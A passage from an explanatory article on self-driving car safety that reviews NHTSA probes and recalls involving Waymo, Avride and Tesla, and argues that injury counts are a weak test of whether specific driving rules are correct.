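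The problem continued after the software update. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In one of them, a car stopped behind a bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

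The recall report is clear enough to trace the incidents before the update to a fault in the rule or in how the software applied it. The later incidents are harder to judge, because the software may still have been wrong or a person hundreds of miles away may have misunderstood the scene. The investigations are still open.

The recall filing listed no collisions, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query* in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. But a car can pass many buses illegally before a child steps out in front of it.

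Speed limits near schools also protect children a driver may not see. In October 2026, NHTSA began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed these limits (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Avride: the AV as the bad driver

The 2011 motorway proof fails when a human driver changes lanes without checking that the space is free. AVs in Texas seem to have made the same mistake around human drivers. NHTSA began investigating Avride, an Uber partner, in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to The Machine Record, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked their lane. One person had a minor injury.

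All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, but the monitors did not prevent the crashes. Avride replied that its rate of incidents per mile had steadily fallen. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because older versions of the software might make them change lanes, merge or veer without giving way or keeping a safe distance.

The recall attributes much of the fault to Avride's software, but it does not establish whether the software failed to detect the other vehicles or detected them and misjudged the gap. A formal lane-change check like the one in the 2011 proof would prevent a misjudged gap but not a missed detection, because the lane looks free when the sensors miss a car.

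Avride could correct the fault behind these crashes in all 223 cars with one update, but nobody can correct human drivers' bad lane changes that way.

### Miami Beach: hit while standing still

In July 2026, a Waymo car in Miami Beach was driving slowly and giving way to a pedestrian when a human-driven car pulled out from the opposite kerb. The Waymo car stopped. The other driver then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the stationary Waymo car. The cyclist was taken to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record reproduces this account from Waymo's report to NHTSA.

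The AV had stopped before anything touched it, so it had met the standard of passive safety. It could have avoided the contact only by being somewhere else, which would not have prevented the first collision, which apparently caused the injuries. If the account is accurate, another person was at fault. But Waymo wrote the account, and a video or a witness could add details, such as whether the driver took the AV's stopping as an invitation to turn.

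### What crash figures can test

| Case | Where the fault lay | Does the evidence settle it? | What an injury count would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Wrong assumption about where people cross | Yes | One death |
| Cruise | Another driver, then the AV after the impact | Partly | One injury crash |
| Santa Monica | Possibly an assumption about hidden children | Not yet | One minor injury |
| School buses | An incomplete or overridden rule | For the first incidents | Nothing |
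| Avride | The AV's detection or its lane-change rule | Not which of the two | One minor injury from 16 crashes |
| Miami Beach | Another driver | If Waymo's account is right | One serious injury |

Injury counts are a poor guide to which rules need work. They would include the Miami Beach case, where the AV seems to have done nothing wrong, but miss every school bus that an AV passed illegally. Waymo has a low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving, but it has trouble with school buses, a comparatively rare situation.

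Crash figures also reflect the combined effect of the sensors, the planner, the remote staff and the people nearby. A low crash rate can't show that a particular rule is correct, because good sensors or a low speed may have made up for a bad rule. A single crash can at most show that one of a proof's assumptions was false on that occasion, but a large set of crashes can show which assumptions fail often enough to hurt people. The rear-end figures for AVs strongly suggest that designers should pay more attention to the driver behind.

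Proving a very low crash rate takes an enormous amount of driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that many people consider the amount needed to show a tolerable rate unaffordable. Based on the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, a fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. By then its software would have changed many times. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, which is reasonable for measuring the service as a whole, but most of those miles provide little evidence about a rule that changed last month.

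A better test of a rule would count all the situations in which it applies. For school buses, an operator would count how many signalling buses its cars met and how many they passed. Nineteen illegal passes among 100 buses would mean that the software failed often, while 19 among 10,000 would suggest a rare fault that engineers might struggle to reproduce. For pedestrians, the operator could count how often people near its cars moved faster than the software assumed, including the many times when nobody was hurt. Koschi and Althoff did this on a small scale near Munich, and a fleet the size of Waymo's could probably collect more such data in a day than their whole study did.
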